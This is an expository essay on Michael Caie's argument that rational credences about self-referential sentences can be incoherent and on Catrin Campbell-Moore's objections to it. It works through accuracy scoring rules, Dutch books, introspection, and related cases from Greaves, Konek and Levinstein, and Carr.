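# Catrin Campbell-Moore's reply to Michael Caie on rational probabilistic incoherence

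## Caie's 2013 argument that rational credences can be incoherent

In 2013 Michael Caie argued in the *Philosophical Review* that it can be rational for a person's degrees of belief to break the laws of probability, because whether some sentences are true depends on how strongly that person believes them. Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in the same journal in 2015. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work, she showed that the laws of probability are not the reason introspection fails in such cases, and that Caie's revised standard of accuracy has several problems.

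### Credences and the accuracy argument

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Somebody about to roll a die might have credence 1/6 that it will land on six and 1/2 that it will land on an even number. If she swapped these credences, something would be wrong, since six is an even number. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011).

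The axioms of probability rule out mistakes of this sort. They require credence 1 in logical truths and credence 0 in contradictions. When two sentences cannot both be true, the credence in their disjunction must equal the sum of the credences in each. Credences that obey the axioms are coherent, so coherent credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and logically equivalent sentences get the same credence. Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences are coherent.

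One traditional defence of probabilism is based on betting. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 that a coin will land heads and 0.6 that it will land tails. Given her credences, 70p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, and 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 on tails. If she buys both, she spends £1.30 and collects £1, however the coin lands. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, which are each fair given the agent's credences but together guarantee a loss. In ordinary cases, an agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book exactly when her credences are incoherent.

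Caie mainly attacked the defence of coherence that appeals to accuracy rather than money. It holds that an epistemically rational person tries to represent the world as accurately as she can, and that coherent credences serve this goal best. Caie meant his article to show that the second claim is false, according to its abstract on PhilPeople.

To understand the view Caie opposed, we need a way to score the accuracy of credences. An inaccuracy measure, or scoring rule, scores how far credences lie from the truth values, where 1 is truth and 0 is falsity, so lower scores are better. The usual example is the Brier score, which is the average of the squared gaps between the credence in each sentence and its truth value. Some authors add the squares instead of averaging them, which doubles every score for a sentence and its negation but changes no comparison. If the coin lands heads, credences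 of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails have gaps of 0.3 and 0.6, giving a Brier score of 0.225. If it lands tails, the gaps are 0.7 and 0.4 and the score is 0.325.

Credences of 0.55 in heads and 0.45 in tails are coherent. They score 0.2025 if the coin lands heads and 0.3025 if it lands tails, and are more accurate than 0.7 and 0.6 either way. The person with 0.7 and 0.6 could therefore know, before the toss and without any evidence about the coin, that her credences were less accurate than they could have been.

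James Joyce proved in 1998 that this always happens. For any inaccuracy measure that meets certain conditions, which the Brier score does, and for any incoherent credences, some coherent credences are more accurate in every possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes this as the original dominance argument for probabilism. A picture shows why it holds for two sentences. Credence in heads runs along one side of a square, and credence in tails runs up the other. The two possible worlds are opposite corners, and the coherent pairs of credences lie on the diagonal between them. A pair's Brier score in a world grows with its distance from that world's corner. Moving from any point off the diagonal to the nearest point on it brings the pair closer to both corners. A point already on the diagonal can't be improved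 this way, because the diagonal is the shortest path between the corners, so no other point is closer to both.

Joyce needed two more premises to get from the theorem to probabilism. The first is that only accuracy matters in assessing credences epistemically. The second, which fails in Caie's cases, is dominance, the principle from decision theory that one should not choose an option if another is better in every possible world.

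### Alice's promotion and the sentence π

In her Munich doctoral thesis, *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) introduces the problem with a story adapted from one by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she cannot fake how confident she is. He will therefore promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2.

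An undermining sentence is false if one is certain of it and true if one is certain of its negation. "Alice will get the promotion" is an example, because she will not get it if she is certain that she will, and she will get it if she is certain that she won't. Not every sentence whose truth depends on one's credence in it is undermining. In another of Campbell-Moore's cases, modified from one by Jennifer Carr, you will manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will manage it is at least 1/2. Someone certain of success would therefore be right, and so would someone certain of failure.

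Alice's case is peculiar only because whether the sentence is true depends on her own present credence in it. Any uncertainty she has is not about who she is or what day it is, so her case doesn't raise the puzzles about self-locating belief.

Let π be a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in π is below 1/2. Alice's story gives one such sentence, but we can also construct one in formal logic, and Campbell-Moore explains why we should not simply design a language that excludes it. Suppose we want a formal language in which we can state that every logical truth has probability 1, or that Artemisa is certain that Chris is neither fully certain nor fully dismissive of at least one thing. Both statements generalise over sentences. The natural way to express them is to give each sentence a code number and treat "has probability at least 1/2" as a predicate of those numbers,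 like "is even". If the language also contains ordinary arithmetic, we can apply the diagonal lemma, which is also used to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorems. By this lemma, for any property the language can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the statement that it itself has that property. Applying the lemma to the property of not having probability at least 1/2, with probability read as the agent's credence, gives π.

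We can avoid π by using a weaker language. Following Alfred Tarski's treatment of truth, we could use a hierarchy of languages, each able to express only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. Or we could treat "it is probable that" as an operator which, like "not", attaches to a sentence to form a longer one. Neither kind of language contains π by itself, but neither can easily express the generalisations above. This is a real drawback, though some might accept it.

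Banning self-referential sentences like π would not remove Alice's case, however. The sentence "Alice will be promoted" mentions only Alice and her job, and her boss's character is what links it to her credence. Any language rich enough to describe the situation can include the premise that she gets the promotion if and only if her credence in it is below 1/2, and then the problems with π return. Campbell-Moore gives another example, in which a candidate named Smith announces that he has no high credence in anything the future Prime Minister says that day. Smith is going to win, though he doesn't know it, so his remark is about itself, which its grammar does not reveal. Saul Kripke made the same point about truth in 1975, when he observed that whether an ordinary remark is paradoxical can depend on the facts, so paradoxical remarks cannot be identified by their form.

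Alice may not know about her boss's insecurity, in which case she can have any credence in her sentence without noticing a problem. The link between π and the credence in it is a theorem of arithmetic, so there is no comparable fact to be ignorant of. Campbell-Moore therefore treats π as a model of Alice's case on the assumption that the boss's policy is common knowledge.

### Coherence against introspection

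Caie gave two arguments against probabilism. The simpler one is that it conflicts with introspection, the principle that an agent whose credences meet some condition is certain that they meet it. The version used here says that if her credence in a sentence is at least 1/2, she is certain that her credence is at least 1/2, and if it is not at least 1/2, she is certain that it is not. Real people don't know their own minds this well, but the principle seems a harmless ideal, and it would be surprising if it were logically impossible to meet.

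Campbell-Moore gives a short proof that coherence and introspection conflict, which she describes as very similar to Caie's. The proof has two cases, depending on whether the agent's credence in π is at least 1/2.

Suppose that the agent's credence in π is at least 1/2. By introspection, she has credence 1 in the sentence "my credence in π is at least 1/2", so by coherence she has credence 0 in its negation. But π is provably equivalent to that negation, and coherent credences are the same for equivalent sentences, so her credence in π is 0. This contradicts the supposition.

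Suppose instead that her credence in π is below 1/2. By introspection, she has credence 1 in "my credence in π is not at least 1/2". That sentence is equivalent to π, so by coherence her credence in π is 1, which is not below 1/2.

The proof uses both halves of introspection, one in each case. The only consequences of coherence it uses are that certainty in a sentence requires credence 0 in its negation and that equivalent sentences get the same credence. It also assumes that the agent has an exact credence in π, a single number that is either at least 1/2 or below it, and that she treats π as equivalent to the statement about her credence.

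In Alice's case, one could resist the argument at that last step. Campbell-Moore reports that Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person should never believe she is an anti-expert, someone whose opinions on a matter are reliably wrong. On their view, Alice should refuse to believe that her promotion depends on her credence in this way, however good her evidence about her boss. That is a strange response to good evidence, and it is not available for π, because anyone certain of basic arithmetic is committed to the equivalence. Campbell-Moore also points out that the contradiction arises even if Alice does not believe the equivalence, as long as she has the same credence in the promotion as in the statement that her credence in it is below 1/2.

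So an agent with exact credences and ordinary logic cannot be both coherent and fully introspective about π. Caie took this as a reason to give up probabilism. By itself it is not a very strong reason, since the proof shows only that the principles conflict, and a defender of probabilism can reject the requirement of perfect introspection instead. Caie needed a reason to give up coherence in particular, and he meant his argument from accuracy to supply one.

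### Accuracy in the world that would be actual

Joyce compares two sets of credences by asking, for each world, which set is more accurate there, holding that world fixed. This makes sense for a coin, because how it lands doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Caie argued that it doesn't make sense for π, because the agent's credence in π determines whether π is true. No world exists in which she has that credence and π has the other truth value, so how accurate she would be there seems irrelevant.

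Caie therefore proposed treating having certain credences like an action and judging it by its result. Under the resulting rule, the self-inaccuracy criterion, an agent should have the credences c that minimize the inaccuracy of c in w(c), the world that would be actual if she had them. In the deliberately simple setting Campbell-Moore describes, the agent has exact credences and is introspective, the logic is classical, and no outside fact affects the sentences in question, so the choice of credences settles every truth value that matters.

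Let x be the credence in π and y the credence in its negation, ¬π.

If x is at least 1/2, then π is false and ¬π is true. The credences differ from the truth values by x and 1 − y, so the Brier score is ½[x² + (1 − y)²]. This is lowest when x = 1/2 and y = 1, where it equals ½ × ¼ = 1/8.

If x is below 1/2, then π is true and ¬π is false. The gaps are 1 − x and y, and the score is ½[(1 − x)² + y²]. The best y is now 0, and the score falls toward 1/8 as x approaches 1/2. Since x must stay below 1/2, every score in this range is above 1/8. Credences of 0.49 and 0, for instance, score about 0.130.

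The most accurate credences are therefore 1/2 in π and 1 in ¬π, which are incoherent because they add up to 1½.

If the credences are coherent, y must equal 1 − x. The score is then x² if x is at least 1/2, and (1 − x)² if x is below 1/2. It is lowest when x and y are both 1/2, where it equals 1/4, twice the inaccuracy of the best incoherent credences. So Alice is most accurate if she is certain that she will not get the promotion but has credence 1/2 that she will.

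Whatever credence the agent has in π, it will miss the truth by at least 1/2. She can still get ¬π exactly right, but only if her credences are incoherent. Coherence requires her credences in π and ¬π to sum to 1, so her credence in ¬π would miss the truth by as much as her credence in π does.

Joyce's theorem still applies to this incoherent pair, so some coherent pair must be more accurate whether π is true or false. Credences of 1/4 and 3/4 are an example. The table gives Brier scores for several pairs, first in each world separately and then in the world that would be actual if the agent had those credences.

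| Credence in π | Credence in ¬π | Score if π is true | Score if π is false | Truth value of π given these credences | Score in that world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 5/8 | 1/8 | false | 1/8 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | false | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 1/16 | true | 9/16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | false | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | true | 1 |

Credences of 1/4 and 3/4 beat 1/2 and 1 in both of the middle columns, 9/16 against 5/8 and 1/16 against 1/8. But an agent who moved to them in the hope of scoring 1/16 would then have a credence below 1/2 in π, which would make π true, so she would score 9/16. Every other pair that dominates the winner also does worse than the winner once somebody has it. To beat 1/8 in the world where π is false, a pair must have a credence below 1/2 in π and above 1/2 in ¬π, and anyone who has such a pair makes π true and scores worse than 1/4.

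Decision theorists had independent reasons to distrust dominance here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a learner driver who would rather not practise. Passing is worth 15 to her without practice and 10 with it; failing is worth 7 without practice and 2 with it. Not practising is better by 5 whether she passes or fails, so by dominance she should not practise. But she knows that she will pass if she practises and fail if she does not, so she is really choosing between 10 for practising and 7 for not practising. Dominance is a good principle only when the choice makes no difference to which world is actual. Joyce's argument for probabilism relies on dominance, but in the case of π the choice of credences does make a difference.

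Caie's result does not depend on squaring the gaps. Campbell-Moore credits him with the unpublished generalisation that credences of 1/2 in π and 1 in ¬π are best on any inaccuracy measure that depends only on the sizes of the gaps and improves whenever credences move towards the truth. This fits the reasoning above, since the gap on π cannot be smaller than 1/2, nor the gap on ¬π smaller than 0, and this pair achieves both. A defender of probabilism would therefore find it hard to escape Caie's result on π by changing the scoring rule.

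Incoherent credences can also be almost perfectly accurate. The same encyclopedia entry describes a case, based on examples by Caie and Greaves, in which a mind-reader controls whether a sentence A is true. If your credences are 0.99 in A and 0.005 in its negation, he makes A true. If they are anything else, he makes A false when your credence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise. The first pair of credences adds up to 0.995, so it is slightly incoherent, and its Brier score is 0.0000625. All other pairs score at least 1/8, two thousand times as much. If accuracy is the only thing that counts, and it counts in the way Caie supposed, it is hard to see a reason to be coherent here. Betting gives little reason to be coherent in the case of π either, since every credence in π, coherent or not, is open to a Dutch book.

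The argument therefore depends on the step from ordinary decisions to credences, which assumes that a person should assess a state of belief by what would be true if she were in it. If we grant this, Caie's two arguments fit together rather well on π. The agent has credence 1/2 in π, so the sentence "my credence in π is at least 1/2" is true. She can also have a fully accurate credence in that sentence, and by the self-inaccuracy criterion she should be certain of it. She is then incoherent, but she knows that her credence in π is at least 1/2, which no coherent agent with that credence could know.

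## Campbell-Moore's 2015 objections

Campbell-Moore did not dispute Caie's calculation about π, but she applied his self-inaccuracy criterion to other sentences and argued that the results are hard to accept. In the abstract of her reply, available on PhilPeople, she objects that the criterion conflicts with Dutch book considerations, depends on the scoring rule, and leads to failures of introspection. The second part of her thesis, which grew out of the article, gives worked examples of all three objections.

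### Introspection without coherence

Caie's simpler argument against probabilism was that no coherent agent can be introspective about π. This supports his own view only if agents who follow his criterion can do better, as they can with π.

Campbell-Moore replaced π with a slightly different sentence, δ, which is true exactly when the agent's credence in δ is at most 1/2. The two differ only at exactly 1/2, where π is false and δ is true. If the agent's credence x in δ is 1/2 or lower, δ is true and her credence is off by 1 − x, which is smallest when x is 1/2. If x is above 1/2, δ is false and her credence is off by x, which is more than 1/2. Caie's criterion therefore requires credence 1/2 in δ. An introspective agent with that credence would be certain that her credence in δ is at most 1/2. But that claim is δ itself, so the criterion requires her to be only half sure of a fact about her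 own mind.

In the case of π, she should be certain of the fact that ¬π, and she can raise her credence in ¬π to 1 without changing whether π is true. The case of δ differs because the fact she should be certain of is δ itself, which becomes false if she raises her credence in it above 1/2.

The argument treats δ and "my credence in δ is at most 1/2" as interchangeable. If we construct δ with the diagonal lemma, they are different sentences, though provably equivalent. An agent could then have credence 1/2 in δ and credence 1 in the statement about her credence. Both sentences would be true, so she would miss by 1/2 on the first and by 0 on the second, and no other credences would be more accurate. By Caie's criterion, she should have exactly these credences, which are introspective. The same holds if we change Alice's story so that her boss promotes her exactly when her credence that she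 will be promoted is at most 1/2. "Alice will be promoted" and "Alice's credence that she will be promoted is at most 1/2" are different sentences, so she can be certain of her credence while having credence 1/2 in the promotion.

So the objection needs either a rule that provably equivalent sentences get equal credence, which Caie's criterion doesn't respect, or a δ that is itself the sentence about the credence. The second is easy to supply. If a card reads "my credence in Delta is at most 1/2", and "Delta" names the sentence on the card, then being certain that one's credence in Delta is at most 1/2 is being certain of Delta. Caie could reply that the agent may still know the same fact under another description, by being certain of "my credence in the sentence on the card is at most 1/2". That is a fair reply, but it leaves her certain of something under one name and half sure of it under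 another, while knowing that both names belong to the same sentence.

Incoherent agents can be fully introspective about Delta. Suppose someone has credence 0.51 in Delta and 1 in its negation. Her credence in Delta is above 1/2, so Delta is false, as she is certain it is. Her Brier score is about 0.130. Caie's criterion forbids these credences only because 1/2 in Delta and 0 in its negation score 0.125. She could lower her credence in Delta towards 1/2 and bring her score as close to 0.125 as she liked, but she could not reach 0.125 while staying introspective.

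No coherent agent can be introspective about Delta either, by much the same proof as for π. The abstract's claim that probabilism "isn't to blame" for the failure of introspection is therefore a little strong, since coherence and Caie's criterion are each enough to rule introspection out. But Caie can no longer offer introspection as a reason to prefer his criterion to coherence. That leaves his argument from accuracy, which doesn't rely on introspection because the calculation depends on what an agent's credences make true, not on what she knows about them.

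### Different scoring rules, different credences

The choice of inaccuracy measure makes little difference for π, as Caie showed in his unpublished generalisation. In 2015 Campbell-Moore presented a sentence, σ, for which the choice matters a good deal. The sentence is true if either the agent's credence in σ is at most 0.5, or her credence in σ is at most 0.6 and her credence in ¬σ is at least 0.2. Otherwise it is false.

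An agent who wants to be accurate about σ does best to keep it true, with a high credence in σ and a low one in ¬σ. If her credence in ¬σ is 0, σ is true only if her credence in σ is at most 0.5. If she raises her credence in ¬σ to 0.2, her credence in σ can be as high as 0.6. The first option leaves one credence 0.5 away from the truth value, while the second leaves her credences in σ and ¬σ off by 0.4 and 0.2. Making σ false doesn't help, because if she were certain of ¬σ, she would need a credence above 0.6 in σ, which would be more than 0.6 away from σ's truth value of 0.

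The table compares the two options on three measures. The average absolute gap is like the Brier score without the squaring. The logarithmic score is the sum of −ln(c) for each true sentence and −ln(1 − c) for each false one, where c is the credence in that sentence.

| Inaccuracy measure | 0.5 in σ, 0 in ¬σ | 0.6 in σ, 0.2 in ¬σ | More accurate credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.6 and 0.2 |
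| Average absolute gap | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.693 | 0.734 | 0.5 and 0 |

Squaring penalises one large gap more than two moderate ones, so the Brier score favours spreading the error. Campbell-Moore introduces the example in her thesis as a contrast between the Brier and logarithmic scores, but according to the theorem that follows, both favour 0.6 and 0.2. The figures above support her introduction. The theorem would hold for a logarithmic score that counted only the credence in whichever sentence is true, since that would give 0.693 against 0.511.

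The logarithmic score's disagreement with the Brier score matters because Caie would have good reason to ignore the absolute gap. Most philosophers who argue from accuracy want a measure to be strictly proper, meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects her own credences to score better than any others. The absolute gap is not strictly proper. Someone with credence 0.7 that a coin will land heads expects a gap of 0.42 from her own credence and only 0.3 from credence 1, so she would expect certainty to make her more accurate.

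The ordinary accuracy argument for coherence also fails if inaccuracy is measured by the absolute gap. B. A. Levinstein's *Accuracy Uncomposed* (2017) gives the example of a ball drawn from an urn that holds one red, one green and one white ball. A coherent agent has credence 1/3 in each colour, and an incoherent agent has credence 0 in each. Whichever ball is drawn, the coherent agent's gaps add up to 4/3 and the incoherent agent's to 1, so the incoherent agent counts as more accurate. (Levinstein gives 5/3 for the coherent agent, a slip that doesn't affect the comparison.) Caie argues against coherence for sentences like π, not for cases like the urn, so he can reject the absolute gap for the same reason as everyone else. He can't reject the logarithmic score for that reason, because it is strictly proper, like the Brier score.

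Campbell-Moore proved that sentences like σ exist for most pairs of measures, provided the language is rich enough to describe the relevant sets of credences. A more general result underlies this one. If a pair of credences in a sentence and its negation would have a Brier score below 1/4 in one of the two worlds, we can construct a sentence for which Caie's criterion demands exactly those credences. For example, credences of 0.8 in a sentence and 0.5 in its negation score 0.145 if the sentence is true. Let the sentence be true if the agent has exactly these credences, or any credences that would score worse than 0.145 if it were true, and false otherwise. An agent who tries to improve on 0.145 by moving closer to the truth makes the sentence false and scores above 0.38. Any other change also makes her score worse.

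Campbell-Moore thinks her result rules out replacing the probability axioms with a weaker set of laws that covers π as well as ordinary sentences about coins, which someone persuaded by Caie's argument might have hoped to do. The criterion's requirements for an agent depend on the details of the sentence she is considering, and almost any combination of credences reasonably near the truth will be mandatory for some sentence.

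Campbell-Moore describes four ways Caie could accept the dependence on the measure. He could argue that one measure is correct. He could hold that the right measure varies with the agent and her situation. He could treat "inaccuracy" as a vague word that several measures make precise, and count an agent as rational if she does best on at least one of them. Or he could say that one measure is correct but we don't know which, in which case an agent may be unable to tell whether she is rational.

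Defenders of probabilism face a version of the same problem, because different accuracy measures may recommend different coherent replacements for the same incoherent credences, and perhaps no replacement is better on every measure. But a wide class of measures agree that the incoherent credences are irrational, so a probabilist has to defend only the class, whereas Caie must say something about which measure to choose within it. Levinstein doubted that anyone had given a convincing defence even of the class, though he reported that Richard Pettigrew, a leading advocate of the accuracy approach, had proposed an axiom that singles out the Brier score.

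Letting the measure vary with the agent seems the most natural choice for Caie. He assesses having a credence as if it were an action, and what it is rational to do usually depends on what one cares about. If one agent minds a single large error more than two moderate ones and another does not, it isn't very surprising that they should have different credences in σ. But accuracy alone then no longer determines what to believe about such sentences.

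### Accuracy against money

Suppose an agent will buy or sell, at a price equal to her credence in π, a ticket that pays £1 if π is true. If her credence is 0.6, she will pay 60p for the ticket, but π is then false, so she loses 60p. If her credence is 0.3, π is true, so a bookmaker can buy the ticket from her for 30p and collect £1, and she loses 70p. In general, she loses by buying if her credence is 1/2 or more, and by selling if it is lower. Her smallest possible loss is 50p, at a credence of exactly 1/2.

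Campbell-Moore extended this to every undermining sentence. To be safe on every £1 ticket, an agent's credences would have to equal the truth values, which undermining sentences make impossible. Advice to avoid Dutch books is therefore no use here. In a passage of his 2013 article that Campbell-Moore quotes, Caie suggested instead that an agent who is bound to regard some losing bets as fair should, if possible, have credences that minimise her possible loss.

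This rule is incomplete until we specify which bets to count. Consider an agent with credence 1/2 in π and 1 in ¬π. She can lose 50p on a π ticket and nothing on a ¬π ticket, but if she buys one of each, she pays £1.50 for a pair worth £1. An agent with credence 1/2 in both can lose 50p on either ticket separately and nothing on the pair. No credences give the smallest loss on all three. If we add up the three losses, each agent's total is £1, so the incoherent agent has no advantage. The betting argument favours Caie's answer on π only if we exclude combinations of bets or give them less weight.

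Campbell-Moore settled on counting single £1 tickets and taking the average loss. On each ticket, the agent can lose the absolute difference between her credence and the truth value, in pounds. Minimising her average loss is therefore the same as following Caie's accuracy criterion with the absolute difference as the measure of inaccuracy. For π, the best credences by this measure are 1/2 and 1, as they are by the Brier score. For σ, credences of 0.5 and 0 give an average loss of 25p, while the best credences by the Brier score, 0.6 and 0.2, give 30p.

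The conflict in this example depends on the scoring rule and on minimising average loss. The logarithmic score also favours 0.5 and 0, so an agent who uses it has no conflict over σ, though Campbell-Moore's general result supplies other sentences on which she would. If the agent minimises her largest single loss instead of her average loss, the conflict with the Brier score disappears, because 0.6 and 0.2 risk at most 40p, while 0.5 and 0 risk 50p. Patrick LaVictoire suggested this version to Campbell-Moore, who rejected it because on π it permits a range of credences, some of which lose more than they need to on ¬π. The range includes 1/2 in both sentences, so a defender of coherence might not count this as a defect.

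A larger difficulty is that Caie gives Dutch book arguments no normative force. Campbell-Moore acknowledges this and does not argue that they have any. The conflict also arises only if the agent bets at her credences, which Campbell-Moore advises against in such cases. So Caie has not contradicted himself. The objection shows only that nobody can accept both Caie's accuracy criterion with the Brier score and his rule about losses, read as a rule about average losses. For ordinary sentences, the accuracy and betting arguments both lead to coherence, but under Caie's revisions they no longer agree. This does not affect somebody who never relied on the betting argument. For her, the conflict is just another case of two measures disagreeing, one of which is money.

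### Negative credences and equivalent sentences

The thesis adds two results about how much of ordinary rationality Caie's criterion can explain. One drops the assumption that credences lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is above −1/4 and below 1/2. A credence of −1/4 makes the sentence false and is 1/4 away from its truth value, 0. Any credence that makes the sentence true is more than 1/2 away from 1, and any other credence that makes it false is more than 1/4 away from 0. The criterion therefore requires a credence of −1/4.

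The ordinary accuracy argument rules out negative credences without a separate assumption, because a credence of 0 is closer than −1/4 to both truth and falsity. Campbell-Moore concludes that Caie must either find another argument for the usual range or accept that negative credences are sometimes rational. Caie could reasonably reply that the limits of the scale are part of the definition of credence, in which case accuracy doesn't have to justify them. If 0 stands for complete certainty that a sentence is false, it is hard to see what state of mind a lower number could describe. An agent who bet at a credence of −1/4 would pay 25p to get rid of a ticket that could only win her money.

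The other result is harder to dismiss. Campbell-Moore credits Benja Fallenstein with the observation that Caie's criterion requires different credences in π and in "π or a contradiction", for instance "π or 0 = 1", even though the two are equivalent by very simple logic. The credences differ because only the agent's credence in π itself affects whether π is true. The agent does best with credence 1/2 in π, which makes both sentences false, and credence 0 in the longer one, which is then exactly right. She is therefore inaccurate only about π, where some error is unavoidable, and perfectly accurate about every other equivalent sentence.

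Caie already accepts that rational credences can be incoherent, and giving different credences to equivalent sentences is one way of being incoherent, so this objection does not refute him. He could also require equal credence in equivalent sentences and ask which credences are most accurate among those that meet the requirement. The most accurate credences in π and ¬π would still be 1/2 and 1. Anyone who thinks that we have credences in propositions, understood as sets of possible worlds, would already accept the requirement, since π and "π or 0 = 1" are true in the same worlds.

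If Caie allows different credences in equivalent sentences, his criterion leads an agent to have different credences in two sentences that are equivalent by a trivial step of logic. If he forbids them, he loses his best reply about introspection, because an agent with credence 1/2 in δ must then also have credence 1/2 in the statement that her credence in δ is at most 1/2, however we construct δ. He would also be adding a logical constraint that his measure of accuracy does not support. A probabilist can then ask why she may not add the rest of the probability axioms in the same way and recommend the most accurate coherent credences, which are 1/2 in both π and ¬π.

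## Whether accuracy judges adopting a credence or holding it

In her 2015 objections, Campbell-Moore assumed Caie's criterion and worked out its consequences. The wider debate was about whether a person should score credences in the world that would be actual if she had them. Caie's critics distinguished how accurate she would become by adopting some credences from how accurate she currently estimates those credences to be.

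### Greaves's cases

The cases at the centre of this debate come from Hilary Greaves's 2013 article in *Mind*, published the same year as Caie's. In each, someone's credence affects the chance of an event. Konek and Levinstein (2017) discuss three of these cases in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*.

Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of clearing it will equal his credence that he will clear it, whatever that credence is. But if he wants his credence to be close to the truth, he should be certain that he will clear it or certain that he won't. If his credence is x, his expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is 1/4 when x is 1/2 and 0 when x is 0 or 1. Greaves described having conflicting intuitions about whether Bob is permitted to be unsure.

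In Greaves's original version of Alice's story, Alice's chance of promotion is 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will be promoted. Greaves thought that Alice must have credence 1/2, because no other credence matches the chance it produces.

Emily's case is harder. She can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a nearby summerhouse. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2. If Emily is certain of what she sees, each has a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her best credence about each is 1/2. Each of those ten credences is off by 1/2, so her squared errors total 2.5. If she can make herself certain that there is no child in front of her, her squared error about that is 1. But the other ten will definitely come out, and she can be certain of it, so her total is only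 1.

Greaves argued that any theory on which accuracy is the only epistemic goal implies that Emily should take this bribe, though it is plainly irrational to deny that there is a child in front of her. The figures depend on the scoring rule, but Konek and Levinstein note that one can design a similar bribe for any rule.

Emily's credences are coherent whether or not she takes the bribe, so giving up coherence as a requirement does not settle what she should believe. If we extend Caie's criterion to chances by minimising expected inaccuracy, she should take the bribe.

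### Fitting the world

Konek and Levinstein defended the accuracy approach by arguing that taking the bribe is a good thing for Emily to do, if she cares only about accuracy, but leaves her in a bad state.

They start from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If his list includes butter and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when he bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. On this view, actions are good to the extent that they make the world match our desires, and beliefs are good to the extent that they match the world. A belief can also make itself true. If God's belief that there is light causes there to be light, the belief is good because it is accurate, and having caused the light doesn't make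 it any better.

Emily should assess the act of adopting certain credences by how accurate she would be if she adopted them, and the state of having them by her estimate of how well they fit the world as it is. Konek and Levinstein argue that only the assessment of states matters for epistemic rationality. We could score any action by the accuracy it leads to, including building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary, but it isn't epistemically irrational to leave the diary unread.

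On their account, a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers some other set of credences to her own, or ought to prefer it given her evidence. Bob may have any credence. In Greaves's version of the promotion case, Alice must have credence 1/2, since at any other credence x she should prefer 1 − x. Emily must believe that there is a child in front of her.

The verdict on Emily needs an additional principle. Once she has taken the bribe, she is certain that there is no child in front of her and that the other ten will come out, so by her own credences she expects to be perfectly accurate. Konek and Levinstein therefore add that someone who is certain of the chances but has credences that disagree with them should use the chances to estimate accuracy. Given Emily's evidence, the chance that there is a child in front of her is 1, so she should prefer to be certain that there is. They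 admit that this principle doesn't always work, because someone could also bribe her to have false beliefs about the chances. So the distinction between acts and states doesn't explain on its own why Emily should refuse, and the explanation depends largely on the requirement that she judge her credences by her evidence.

They extend the account to Caie's cases, where a credence settles whether a sentence is true without causing anything. An agent should use what she knows about this dependence to estimate how accurate her credences are, but she does not have to exploit it to make them more accurate.

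### Carr's measure

In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr also rejected Caie's conclusion, but she thought defenders of coherence had to give up more than they realised.

In her original version of the handstand case, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand equals your credence that you will manage it. Before you learned this, your credence in success conditional on its being true was 1/2. By conditionalization, the usual rule for responding to evidence, your credence should now be 1/2. But you would be perfectly accurate if you became certain of success or certain of failure, so any rule based on the results of adopting a credence forbids 1/2.

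Carr thinks a credence of 1/2 is perfectly rational. The teacher's information favours neither success nor failure, and it would be odd if it supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but no credence in between. You might also have good evidence from past experience that you will be unsure.

She distinguished two ways of calculating expected accuracy. The consequentialist way takes into account that, if you adopt some credences, you will be in a world where you have them. The nonconsequentialist way ignores this. You take each world you consider possible, work out how accurate the candidate credences would be there, and average the results using your present credences as weights:

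expected accuracy of c′ = Σ c(w) × accuracy of c′ in w

Here c stands for your present credences, c′ for the candidate credences, and the sum runs over the possible worlds w. If your credence that you will do the handstand is 1/2, keeping that credence has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while being certain of success has an expected score of 0.5. Yet you know that if you became certain, your score would be 0.

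Carr points out that accuracy theorists had used the nonconsequentialist calculation all along, mostly without noticing that it differs from expected utility in ordinary decision theory. Joyce's argument for coherence likewise compares credences even in worlds where the agent doesn't have them.

Campbell-Moore accepts Caie's claim that rational belief can be incoherent if it aims at accuracy, but she concludes that it does not aim at accuracy. She doesn't think sentences like π can settle whether it does, because an agent must be either incoherent or unable to rest with her credences, and neither is attractive. The handstand case is a better test because there seems to be nothing wrong with being unsure about it.

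The handstand example is also a problem for a compromise that Joyce suggested in a 2013 talk, that we approve of the act of adopting Caie's credences but criticise the resulting state. Someone who makes herself certain that she will do the handstand ends up with coherent and accurate credences, so there is nothing in the resulting state to criticise.

Carr acknowledges a problem with giving up the aim of accuracy. We can measure how far a set of numbers is from the truth values in a world where nobody has those numbers as credences, but it is much less clear why that distance should matter to somebody deciding what to believe. She argues that until accuracy theorists explain this, they cannot use the nonconsequentialist calculation to justify coherence.

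### Why ignore foreseeable effects?

This gives Caie a good reply to his critics. If an agent cares about accuracy and can foresee that credences of 1/2 in π and 1 in ¬π will make her more accurate than any others would, it is hard to see why she should ignore that.

Konek and Levinstein answer with an analogy. Suppose you want to give your partner a birthday present she wants. You could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. This would be more reliable than trying to work out what she wants, but it would be the wrong way to match the present to her desires.

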